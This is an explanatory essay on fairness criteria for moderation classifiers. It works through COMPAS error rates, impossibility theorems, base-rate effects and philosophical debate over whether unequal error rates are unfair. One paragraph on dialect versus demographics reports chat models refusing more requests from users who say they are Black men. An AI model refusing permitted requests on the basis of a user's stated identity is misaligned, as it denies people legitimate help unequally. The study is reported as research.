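ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a false positive rate of 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white ones. The false negative rates were 28.0% and 47.7%. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

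Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Precision was similar, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so high scores were wrong slightly less often for Black defendants.

Both sides read the same matrices correctly but divided by different totals. Among Black defendants, 805 had a high score but were not rearrested. They are 45% of the 1,795 who were not rearrested and 37% of the 2,174 with a high score. Among white defendants, the 349 who had a high score but were not rearrested are 23% of the 1,488 who were not rearrested and 41% of the 854 with a high score.

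Chouldechova found that the error rates remained unequal at a higher threshold than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly given a high score. The error rates differed because the base rates did, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

### Chouldechova's identity

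Suppose a group has *n* posts and a base rate of *p*. Then *n* × *p* posts are harmful and *n* × (1 − *p*) are harmless, so

TP = *n* × *p* × TPR and FP = *n* × (1 − *p*) × FPR.

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), which means that there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives for every true positive:

FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision.

Substituting the expressions for TP and FP and dividing by *n* × (1 − *p*) gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

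FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. For example, suppose groups D and E have 2,000 posts each, with base rates of 20% and 40%, and a filter has a precision of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.75 for both. In D, the filter catches 300 of the 400 harmful posts. A precision of 0.8 means one wrongful flag for every four correct ones, so the filter also flags 75 of the 1,600 harmless posts, an FPR of 4.7%. In E, it catches 600 of 800 harmful posts and flags 150 of 1,200 harmless ones, an FPR of 12.5%. E's FPR is higher because E has twice as many wrongful flags and fewer harmless posts.

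To lower E's FPR to 4.7%, a developer has to let another rate differ. If precision stays at 80%, E's TPR must fall to 28%. If the TPR stays at 75%, E's precision rises to 91%.

The ratio of the two FPRs, 2.67, equals the ratio of the groups' odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). A better classifier lowers both FPRs, but their ratio stays the same as long as precision and TPR are equal across groups.

For COMPAS, the odds of rearrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, but the FPR was 1.91 times as high. So the base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but not one of this exact size. The FPR ratio was higher mainly because 72% of the Black defendants who were rearrested had a high score, against 52% of the white ones. Equal error rates would have shifted the disparity to precision. If both groups had had the whole sample's FPR (32%) and TPR (63%), precision would have been 67%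 for Black defendants and 56% for white ones.

Predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold despite different base rates if precision is 100%, because the identity then gives an FPR of zero in every group. For example, a filter that catches 30% of the harmful posts in both D and E and never flags a harmless one satisfies both criteria.

### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about scores. Three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: calibration within groups, the same average score for harmful posts in both groups, and the same average score for harmless posts in both groups.

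The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, because 70% of the posts with a score of 0.7 are harmful, and so on for every other score. Let *y* be the average score of the harmful posts and *x* that of the harmless ones. Then

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, or *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

The average score for harmless posts also depends on the odds that a post is harmful. If harmful posts score 0.6 on average in both D and E, harmless posts must average 0.10 in D and 0.27 in E. The two averages for harmless posts can agree only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates the conditions are compatible, but a useless score can also meet them, such as one that gives every post the base rate.

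Chouldechova's result is about decisions at one threshold and uses precision, which covers only the flagged posts. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is about scores and uses calibration, which covers all posts. They apply it to a yes-or-no classifier by treating each decision as a score equal to the share of harmful posts among those that receive it. The cautious filter fails the stricter calibration test because 15% of the posts it passes in D are harmful, compared with 32% in E.

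COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, and the tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness* found them far from calibrated in the literal sense, though their calibration was similar for Black and white defendants. The criteria still conflict, since Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, only a perfect score can both have the same meaning in each group and have the same distribution across groups among people with the same outcome.

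A developer can keep calibration and give up part of equalized odds. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration is compatible with equalising one error rate, such as the FNR, but that any algorithm that achieves both is no better than one that randomises a share of its predictions. A developer can also calibrate the scores and equalise the error rates of the decisions made from them, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. Neither theorem rules this out, but precision will then usually differ between groups.

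### How large the forced gap is

Few auditors expect exact equality, so it matters how much inequality different base rates force. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which scores can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem as stated doesn't quantify "nearly".

Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that allowing small differences between groups removes much of the conflict. For example, suppose precision and TPR are both 77.5% in group D, while group E has a precision of 82.5% and a TPR of 72.5%. The identity then gives FPRs of 5.6% for D and 10.3% for E, so the groups differ by no more than five percentage points on any of the three measures.

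They derived a formula for the case where the FPR, the FNR and accuracy may each differ between groups by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of five points and base rates 20 points apart, 75% of all combinations of FPR and FNR are feasible, including every combination with both error rates below 50%. With base rates 10 points apart, all combinations are feasible. They found no such formula when precision replaced accuracy, so they counted solutions on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points, and solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%.

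Bell and colleagues then tested 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. A solver searched for a selection of people that kept the gaps between groups in FPR, FNR and precision within set limits without lowering overall precision. It found one at every selection size for employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men. It found none at any size for a Ukrainian school exam, where the base rates were 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students. The solver could see the true outcomes, so a success proves only that a fair selection exists, and a model that has to predict the outcomes may not find it.

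Base rates in moderation are usually much lower than in these datasets. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports how annotators labeled random samples of tweets from a single day in 2022. On average 0.7% were hateful, with 0.2% in Kenya and 1.7% in India. If a filter had a precision of 80% and a TPR of 75% in both countries, its FPR would be 0.04% in Kenya and 0.32% in India. That gap is far below a five-point tolerance, but a non-hateful tweet would be more than eight times as likely to be flagged in India as in Kenya. If the filter instead had a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 0.3% in both countries, its precision would be 81% in India and 33% in Kenya. The grid used by Bell and colleagues moves in steps of one point, which is too coarse to represent rates this low.

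The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, however, almost disappears when harmful posts are rare. Smola and Smola show that the flag-rate gap plus the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This lower bound is at most 1.5 percentage points for Kenya and India. For D and E, with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 5%, it is 14 points.

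### Where the base rates come from

Both theorems take the base rates as given, but people may change their behaviour in response to a classifier. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) design a two-stage system. The first stage equalises the error rates by randomising some decisions. The second adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both groups break the rule equally often. The groups' matrices are then identical, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. However, the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. On a platform, one group could receive a longer suspension than another after the same flag, which many users would consider a worse kind of unfairness.

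In moderation research, the base rate often depends on how researchers collected the posts. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), offensive language generally makes up less than 3% of social media content, so dataset creators use text searches or similar methods to find more of it. In *HateDay*'s random sample, 0.3% of Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 33% in the keyword-based sample of Nigerian tweets that *NaijaHate* (2024) used for training. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) considers nearly all of the 63 training datasets it reviews "radically unrepresentative" because abuse is much rarer on real platforms.

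Researchers have a good reason to do this, since a random sample may contain too few harmful posts to measure a TPR. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) includes an extreme case with 56 examples, only two of them positive, one in each group, so each group's TPR can only be 0% or 100%.

The way researchers sample posts can also create a difference in base rates. If they search for many slurs against one group and few against another, 40% of the sampled posts about the first group might be hateful and 20% of those about the second, even if hate against both is equally common on the platform. An imperfect classifier with equal error rates for both groups would have unequal precision on this test set, although its precision on the platform could be equal.

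An auditor who knows the platform's base rate can correct for this, provided that the sampling hasn't changed which kinds of harmful and harmless posts are in the test set. The error rates then carry over, because each uses only one row of the matrix, and

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

A filter with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 4.7% has a precision of 89% at *NaijaHate*'s base rate of 33%, but less than 5% at a base rate of 0.3%.

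A mistake in how ProPublica processed the COMPAS data shows what happens when base rates change. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years, unless they had been rearrested. The data therefore included 998 rearrested people who should also have been dropped. Removing them changes the base rates and precision considerably but hardly affects the error rates.

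| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The correction did not change the false positive rates because they are calculated only from defendants who were not rearrested, and it removed none of them. The false negative rates barely changed because the 998 people removed had almost the same mix of high and low scores as the other rearrested defendants. ProPublica's finding therefore still holds after the correction, but the precision figures behind Northpointe's defence fall by 8 to 10 percentage points.

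Keyword sampling is more harmful because it changes the kinds of posts in each row. Hateful posts with an obvious slur are easier to catch than veiled ones, and harmless posts that contain the same word are easier to flag by mistake. Tonneau and colleagues found that models' average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 40% on academic datasets but only 9.4% on their random tweets. The lower base rate alone would cause some of this drop. But the models also confused hateful posts with merely offensive ones, which were 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language.

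A balanced test set can also hide a conflict that will appear in use. If half of the posts about each group are hateful, a filter with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 0.3% has a precision of 99.6% for both groups, so it passes every test. At the Indian and Kenyan base rates, its precision would differ widely between the groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a similar result for hiring data. Sariola and colleagues resampled the data to equalise the base rates and seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

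## Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Different base rates make some gaps unavoidable, so an auditor needs to know which gaps are unfair. ProPublica treated the higher false positive rate for Black defendants as bias, and an auditor could judge a moderation filter in the same way. The case for doing so has five steps:

1. A wrongful flag harms the author of the post.
2. All authors of harmless posts have an equal claim to keep their posts up.
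3. An author's chance of losing a harmless post should therefore not depend on the author's group.
4. The FPR measures that chance.
5. The FPR should therefore be the same in every group.

If groups A and B from the opening example are groups of authors, people in both groups who write harmless posts have followed the rules, but those in B lose their posts four times as often. A similar argument supports equal FNRs for the groups that posts attack.

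Few people would reject the first two steps. People dispute whether equal claims require equal chances and whether the false positive rate (FPR) measures an author's chance.

### Hellman's defence of error rates

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from a distinction between belief and action. Precision concerns belief, because it measures how confident a reviewer should be that a flagged post is harmful. Fairness is mostly about how institutions act towards people, so the balance between false positives and false negatives matters more to fairness than precision does.

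An institution balances false positives against false negatives according to how bad it considers each error. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts put more weight on avoiding false positives, following the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, but only a balance of probabilities for Black ones, would obviously discriminate. Hellman argues that balancing the errors differently for each group is a form of the same wrong.

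Hellman therefore compares the ratio of FPR to FNR across groups and calls equal ratios "error ratio parity". (Treatment equality uses the numbers of errors instead of the rates.) The ratio is 0.06 for A and 1 for B, which supports the complaint of B's authors.

One could object that B's members also benefit from a strict filter if they are the usual targets of B's harmful posts. The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes a similar point about crime prediction tools, which he would judge by their total effect on a minority. Hellman replies with an invented exam that gives a low grade to 22 of 38 well-prepared men but only 6 of 66 well-prepared women. Unprepared men who never sat the exam may gain because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who sat it. By the same reasoning, protecting some members of B doesn't compensate others for losing harmless posts.

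### Groups whose posts are harder to judge

Suppose two new groups, J and K, have 1,000 posts each. Half of J's posts score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Half of K's posts score 0.4 and half score 0.6. The scores are calibrated (for example, 10% of the posts that score 0.1 are harmful), and the threshold is 0.5 for both groups.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Group J, harmful | 450 | 50 |
| Group J, harmless | 50 | 450 |
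| Group K, harmful | 300 | 200 |
| Group K, harmless | 200 | 300 |

The base rate and the flag rate are 50% in both groups, but the FPR is 10% for J and 40% for K. The filter applies the same standard to everyone, but it removes harmless posts by K's authors at four times the rate for J's. Hellman's ratio does not detect this gap, because each group's FNR equals its FPR and the ratio is 1 for both. Error ratio parity is therefore a different requirement from equal FPRs, and an argument for one does not establish the other.

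Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use differences of this kind to argue against every criterion that compares the groups' confusion matrices. They begin with the costs of each decision. If a post has probability *s* of being harmful, and correct decisions cost nothing, then

expected cost of flagging = (1 − *s*) × cost of a wrongful flag,

expected cost of passing = *s* × cost of a miss.

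Flagging is the cheaper choice when

*s* ≥ cost of a wrongful flag / (cost of a wrongful flag + cost of a miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. If each error is also as bad for one group as for another, the best threshold is the same for every group. Whether a filter applies the same standard to every group depends on how it treats posts near that threshold. But the false positive rate averages over all harmless posts, including those that score far below the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

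Equalising the rates for J and K would require a different standard for each group. The filter could lower K's FPR to 10% by flagging only a random quarter of the posts that score 0.6, but it would then miss 425 of K's 500 harmful posts instead of 200. Alternatively, it could raise J's FPR to 40% by flagging a third of the posts that score 0.1, which would remove 150 more harmless posts and catch about 17 more harmful ones.

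In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give a medical example based on survey data from about 15,000 American adults. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, the FPR is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. Equalising these rates would mean screening some White patients at low risk while skipping Asian patients at higher risk, so members of both groups would be worse off. They also prove that for almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the cost-minimising policy achieves neither equal FPRs nor demographic parity.

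Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues on philosophical grounds that any procedure that relies on predictions exposes people to a risk of error, and that a fair procedure gives proper weight to their interests by choosing a suitable threshold. Long argues that once the threshold is right, calibration is necessary for fairness, but equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient.

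Long's example is a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organisers know only each person's stride length, which predicts height equally well for men and women. They exclude everyone with a long stride. Among people short enough to go, this wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men, so the false positive rates are 20% and 50%. To equalise the rates using stride alone, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

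With calibrated scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate often has the higher FPR. Long states this as a general rule, but it has exceptions. If 60% of J's posts scored 0.9 and 40% scored 0.1, J's base rate would be 58%, against 50% for K, but its FPR would be only 14%. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a gap just because the group with the higher FPR also has the higher base rate.

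The two sides disagree about which authors a filter should treat alike. Those who argue for equal FPRs compare authors whose posts are in fact harmless, while Long, Corbett-Davies and Goel compare authors whose posts look equally likely to be harmful. A filter can use only the evidence it has, so in a case like J and K it can't give every harmless post the same chance of being flagged without treating posts with the same score differently. That is a strong reason to reject the third step as a rule for setting thresholds.

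### When the classifier causes the gap

The objection takes K's scores as given, but K's posts may be hard to judge only for this classifier. Suppose that a better classifier would give half of K's posts a score of 0.1 and half a score of 0.9, as in J. The existing one has seen few posts in K's dialect, or lacks the earlier messages in each thread, so it mixes the two kinds together. A mixture of five posts that deserve 0.1 and three that deserve 0.9 has an average of

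(5 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.4.

If the proportions are reversed, the average is 0.6. Both mixtures are perfectly calibrated, and together they produce exactly K's matrix. So neither the matrix nor a calibration check can show whether K's posts are ambiguous or the classifier lacks the information to tell them apart.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the same effect in the diabetes data. They trained a risk model on age and body mass index measurements that were inaccurate for Asian patients. These patients' scores moved towards the group's average but stayed calibrated. At the 1.5% threshold, the model recommended screening 97% of Asian patients, compared with 81% when the measurements were accurate. The inaccurate data led the model to recommend unnecessary screening for the additional patients.

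If something similar explains K's FPR, its authors have a reasonable complaint even though the threshold is the same for everyone. Hellman doubts that people have a general right to the most accurate test available. But K's authors could complain more narrowly that the developer collected enough data to judge J's posts well and did not do the same for K. This complaint compares the treatment of two groups, so it is about fairness between them.

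However, a high FPR is not a reliable sign of poor information. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS data to build their own model of violent reoffending, and measured how often it ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. It did so 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, although the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. They then made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging people at high and low risk and giving them all their average score. This lowered the FPR, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the model ranked Black defendants correctly 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

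This happens because worse information pushes scores towards the group's average. About 21% of Black defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, and the threshold was 25%, so most of the merged scores fell below it. In the diabetes example the average was above the threshold, so worse information had the opposite effect. An auditor who used the FPR to measure the quality of information would have reached the wrong conclusion about the defendants.

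### Adding posts that nobody would flag

The fourth step of the argument, that the FPR measures an author's chance of a wrongful flag, has a separate problem. Group B has 80 wrongful flags among 800 harmless posts. Suppose its members write 800 more harmless posts, all birthday greetings and weather reports, and the filter passes every one. The FPR falls from 10% to 80 / 1,600, or 5%. But the filter still wrongly flags the same 80 posts, and an author who writes about a sensitive subject is as likely to have a post wrongly flagged as before.

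Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this point with a hypothetical change in policing. Prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against Black people. These new defendants are at low risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The number of Black defendants wrongly detained stays the same while the number who would not reoffend rises, so the FPR for Black defendants falls. This makes the pretrial system look fairer to Black people, even though the new policy harms them.

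A group's FPR is the average chance that a harmless post is wrongly flagged, weighted by how often people in the group write each kind of post. Someone who writes about religion in a dialect that the classifier handles badly may face a 30% chance of a wrongful flag, while someone who posts greetings faces almost none. A defender of equal FPRs could correctly answer that the chance for a random harmless post from B has halved, but authors care about the chance for the posts they write themselves.

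Two groups can therefore have different false positive rates because they write about different things, even if the filter treats each kind of post identically. They can also have equal rates while the filter treats one group worse on every sensitive subject. Using a separate matrix for each subject reduces the problem, though the groups' posts may still differ within a subject.

Precision doesn't change in this example, because the filter never flags the greetings. But adding obviously harmful posts that the filter catches would raise B's precision without changing how the filter treats any harmless post.

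### People and coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to show that unequal error rates can occur without any unfairness. In the example, each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. For simplicity, Hedden assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

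| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact about each person, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. But it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including error ratio parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups. If a fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion isn't a necessary condition of fairness.

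Hedden then extends the argument to people. Suppose any calibrated algorithm predicts, for example, whether borrowers will default, and the borrowers are divided at random between two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up where, although nobody has suffered because of their room.

Hedden acknowledges that the example differs from real cases. Rooms have no history of oppression, and they don't influence what people are like. Real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar risk distributions than the two rooms do. But one counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness.

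Viganò and co-authors reply in *People are not coins*, which they summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They accept that the criteria are not necessary for the fairness of every automated system. But they argue that Hedden's case does not apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria may be necessary for some of these. They reason that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most systems predict what one person will do from data about other, similar people.

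A moderation classifier belongs to the second kind. It learns what a harmful post looks like from other people's posts, and it may have learned from far more posts by J's members than by K's. A developer can often improve a classifier's scores, whereas no one can improve on the coin's label. The rooms also have no effect on the coins, but membership of K may explain why an author uses a dialect that the classifier misreads.

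This last difference matters on Hedden's account of unfairness. Hedden asks whether an algorithm is unfair to people "in virtue of" their group membership, and suggests reading this causally, so that membership must help explain the treatment. The treatment of K's authors could meet that condition if the classifier misreads their dialect. The reply therefore limits what the coin example shows, but it doesn't establish that FPRs must be equal, because K's authors would be objecting to the neglect of their dialect, and the gap would be a symptom of that neglect.

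Hedden's example does not undermine calibration, but calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to reject Black applicants and scores everyone by neighbourhood alone. If Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, and the bank can still refuse creditworthy applicants in mostly Black areas. Each person also belongs to many groups, and scores calibrated by race may not be calibrated by age or religion.

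Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration either. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not normally regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in settings such as hiring, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition called Spanning. Calibration implies Spanning, but Spanning, unlike calibration, is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. If fairness requires only Spanning, the impossibility results do not rule out meeting that requirement while also equalizing error rates.

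### What an auditor can conclude from a gap

A gap in error rates does not prove unfairness. Even the gap between A and B, where one group has more wrongful flags and the other more misses, could come from calibrated scores and a shared threshold of 0.5. For example, A's flagged posts could all score 0.857 and its passed posts 0.093, while B's score 0.692 and 0.027. Each score equals the share of harmful posts among the posts that receive it, so the scores are calibrated, and applying the threshold to them reproduces both matrices exactly.

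The same construction works for any group whose precision is above the threshold and whose passed posts are harmful at a rate below it. But if a group's precision is below the threshold by more than chance would explain, and the test set has the platform's usual mix of posts, the group's scores must overstate the risk. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, calibrated scores cannot produce a group in which most flags are wrong. Precision that far below the threshold would be much stronger evidence of a problem than a difference in FPR.

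A gap in error rates is evidence of unfairness to the extent that an unfair filter is more likely to produce it than a fair one. Almost any pair of risk distributions produces some gap, so the existence of a gap is very weak evidence. A large gap is stronger evidence when the groups have similar base rates and write similar kinds of posts, because fewer explanations other than unfairness remain. Hedden accepts that violations of equal error rates can be prima facie evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on base rates and on the mix of clear and unclear cases.

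Hellman reaches a similar position from the other side of the debate. A confusion matrix groups people for whom there is strong evidence with people for whom there is little, so Hellman concedes that error rates don't directly show whether an institution weighs errors equally. But Hellman considers unequal error rates a reason to spend money on checking the data, and a stronger reason when the group has suffered discrimination.

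Accurate data can still reflect an earlier wrong. In Hellman's example, a parole board learns that victims of child abuse reoffend more often. If the board keeps them in prison longer for that reason, it adds to the injustice they have already suffered, even if the prediction is accurate. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". No statistical check can settle whether an institution should act on such a prediction.

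Other explanations are easier to test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend regressing outcomes on scores and group membership. A group coefficient near zero suggests that the scores are calibrated. Without calibration, the same threshold corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups. When their diabetes model left out race, a predicted risk of 1.5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients.

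If the scores are calibrated, the auditor can look for information that the classifier lacks. Reviewers who know K's dialect could judge a sample of K's posts with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, first from the text alone and then with the whole thread. If the thread lets them tell harmful posts from harmless ones, the classifier is missing usable context. If they still can't tell, the posts are probably ambiguous.

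The remedy also depends on why the error rates differ, and forcing them to be equal can harm the group with the worse prospects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied a programme with about 1,000 places for patients likely to have high medical costs. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs gave 205 places to Black patients. Equalising the false negative rates cut this to 113, because Black patients already had the lower rate. For K, a classifier that could use the missing context might lower the FPR from 40% to J's 10%, and would also reduce the false negatives.

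## Deciding which group a text belongs to

To build separate matrices for groups such as A and B, an auditor needs to know which posts belong to which group. The auditor can sort posts by who wrote them, whom they mention, whom they attack, or which language or dialect they use, and the same post can fall into a different group under each criterion.

### One post, four groups

Suppose a Black woman writes, in African American English, that a neighbour told a Muslim family to go home and nobody on the street spoke up. The post is harmless, but the filter flags it. Such a mistake is plausible. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) found that hate-speech detectors score a text as more hateful merely because it mentions certain groups. They warn that detectors might flag posts that express anger at hate.

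| The auditor sorts posts by | The wrongful flag counts against |
|---|---|
| Author | Black authors, women, or Black women |
| Group mentioned | Muslims |
| Group attacked | No group, because the post attacks nobody |
| Language or dialect | African American English |

If an auditor assigns each post to the demographic group it attacks, each group's matrix has only the harmful row, because harmless posts attack nobody. The auditor can calculate a false negative rate from that row, but has to add harmless posts that mention the group to calculate a false positive rate.

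Suppose a white man writes that Muslims should be driven out of town, and the filter passes the post. In an audit by author, this miss raises the false negative rate (FNR) for white authors, although the author benefits because his post stays up. In an audit by target, it raises the FNR for Muslims, whom the post harms. A high FNR therefore suggests that the filter is lenient towards a group when the group is defined by author, but that it fails to protect the group when defined by target.

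Whether a post is harmful can also depend on who wrote it. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. Gender-queer annotators judged each post twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming that the author did not. The same words can belong in the harmless row for one author and the harmful row for another, so an audit that sorts posts only by the group they mention mixes the two cases.

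Dialect and stated identity can give opposite results. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two open-weight chat models. The models refused more often when the user's message said he was a Black man, but almost never refused when the instruction was in African American English with no stated identity. The study measured chatbot refusals rather than moderation decisions, and the researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves. Still, using dialect as a stand-in for stated race would have led to the wrong conclusion about which users the models refuse.

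The language of a text is also distinct from the demographic group of its writer. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial safety system on synthetic messages in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The system detected harm in Ukrainian and Surzhyk at least as often as in English. The study, which a company commissioned, compared languages, so it doesn't show how the system treats Ukrainians, many of whom also write in English.

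### Where group labels come from

The most direct way to learn an author's group is to ask the author, but many platforms don't ask, and those that do seldom share the answers with outside auditors. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* that people may also conceal their group for fear of mistreatment. Some answers arrive too late to be useful. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* that delays in reporting race differed between racial groups in the records of more than five million American patients. For individual medical practices, the delays often changed the measured prevalence of a health outcome by 10 percentage points or more.

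Account data can fill some of the gaps. Dorn and colleagues took their posts from about 3,000 Twitter users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, which leaves out users who prefer not to list them. LinkedIn infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). A common method in the United States estimates the probability that a person is of each race by combining their surname and address with census data. Imana and colleagues applied it to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, whose voter file records race, and assigned a race whenever its probability exceeded 50%. Of the people the method classed as Black, 47% were white.

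A dialect classifier can assign a text to a group using only the text. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses one trained on 60 million tweets and their locations. It gives each tweet a probability for each of four categories, including African American English and "white-aligned" English. Dialect is a crude proxy for race, because many Black Americans don't write in African American English, or do so only in some posts.

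Annotators can tag the groups that a post mentions or attacks. *Fairly Accurate* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2025) uses a dataset in which annotators mark every group a post is "directed at or about", whether or not the post is toxic. An auditor can use these tags to fill both the toxic and non-toxic rows of each group's matrix, but the tags don't distinguish attacks from mentions. For example, one harmless comment says that women and non-white people are at a disadvantage in hiring. It is tagged with six racial and ethnic groups, so wrongly flagging it would add a false positive to all six matrices. Because the groups share posts, the auditor can't use a significance test that assumes independent samples.

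Researchers can also choose the group first and then create the text. Some insert different group names into a fixed template, so the group mentioned is certain, but the sentences may be unlike ordinary posts. Dorn and colleagues had to leave out most slurs against non-binary people because they didn't fit the grammar of the templates. Other researchers have a language model write posts for invented personas, as in the COUNTER dataset of extremist posts. The label is then the group the model was imitating, and no member of that group wrote the text.

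### How wrong group labels change a gap

Random mistakes in group labels make a gap look smaller. In the opening example, A and B have 800 harmless posts each, with 20 and 80 wrongful flags. If the auditor's labels put a random 20% of each group's posts in the other group, the audit will count about 32 wrongful flags for A and 68 for B, and the gap in false positive rates will shrink from 7.5 percentage points to about 4.5.

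| | Harmless posts from A | Harmless posts from B | Wrongful flags | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 640 | 160 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 4.0% |
| Labelled B | 160 | 640 | 4 + 64 = 68 | 8.5% |

The measured gap is 4.5 percentage points, which is 60% of the true gap of 7.5 points. The general rule is

measured gap = (1 − *α* − *β*) × true gap,

where *α* is the share of posts labelled A that really belong to B, and *β* is the share labelled B that really belong to A. Here the factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Lamy and colleagues proved this for gaps in both flag rates and error rates. If *α* and *β* add up to 1, the labels contain no information about the groups and the measured gap is zero.

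Mislabelling distorts the measured gap more when one group is small. If A had 900 harmless posts and B had 100, the same 20% swap would label 180 of A's posts as B and only 20 of B's posts as A. About 69% of the posts labelled B would then come from A, and the measured gap would be just 28% of the true one. The error rates in the North Carolina sample would have a similar effect. There, 47% of the people classed as Black were white, and 14% of those classed as white were Black. If those mistakes were random, the measured gap would be less than 40% of the true one.

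An auditor who knows *α* and *β* can divide the measured gap by the factor to recover the true gap (4.5 / 0.6 = 7.5), though the division magnifies any sampling error. Imana and colleagues developed a related correction for audits of how platforms deliver advertisements. In simulations with a target audience of 10,000 people, audits using inferred race missed moderate disparities that audits using true race would have detected, and the correction made those disparities detectable.

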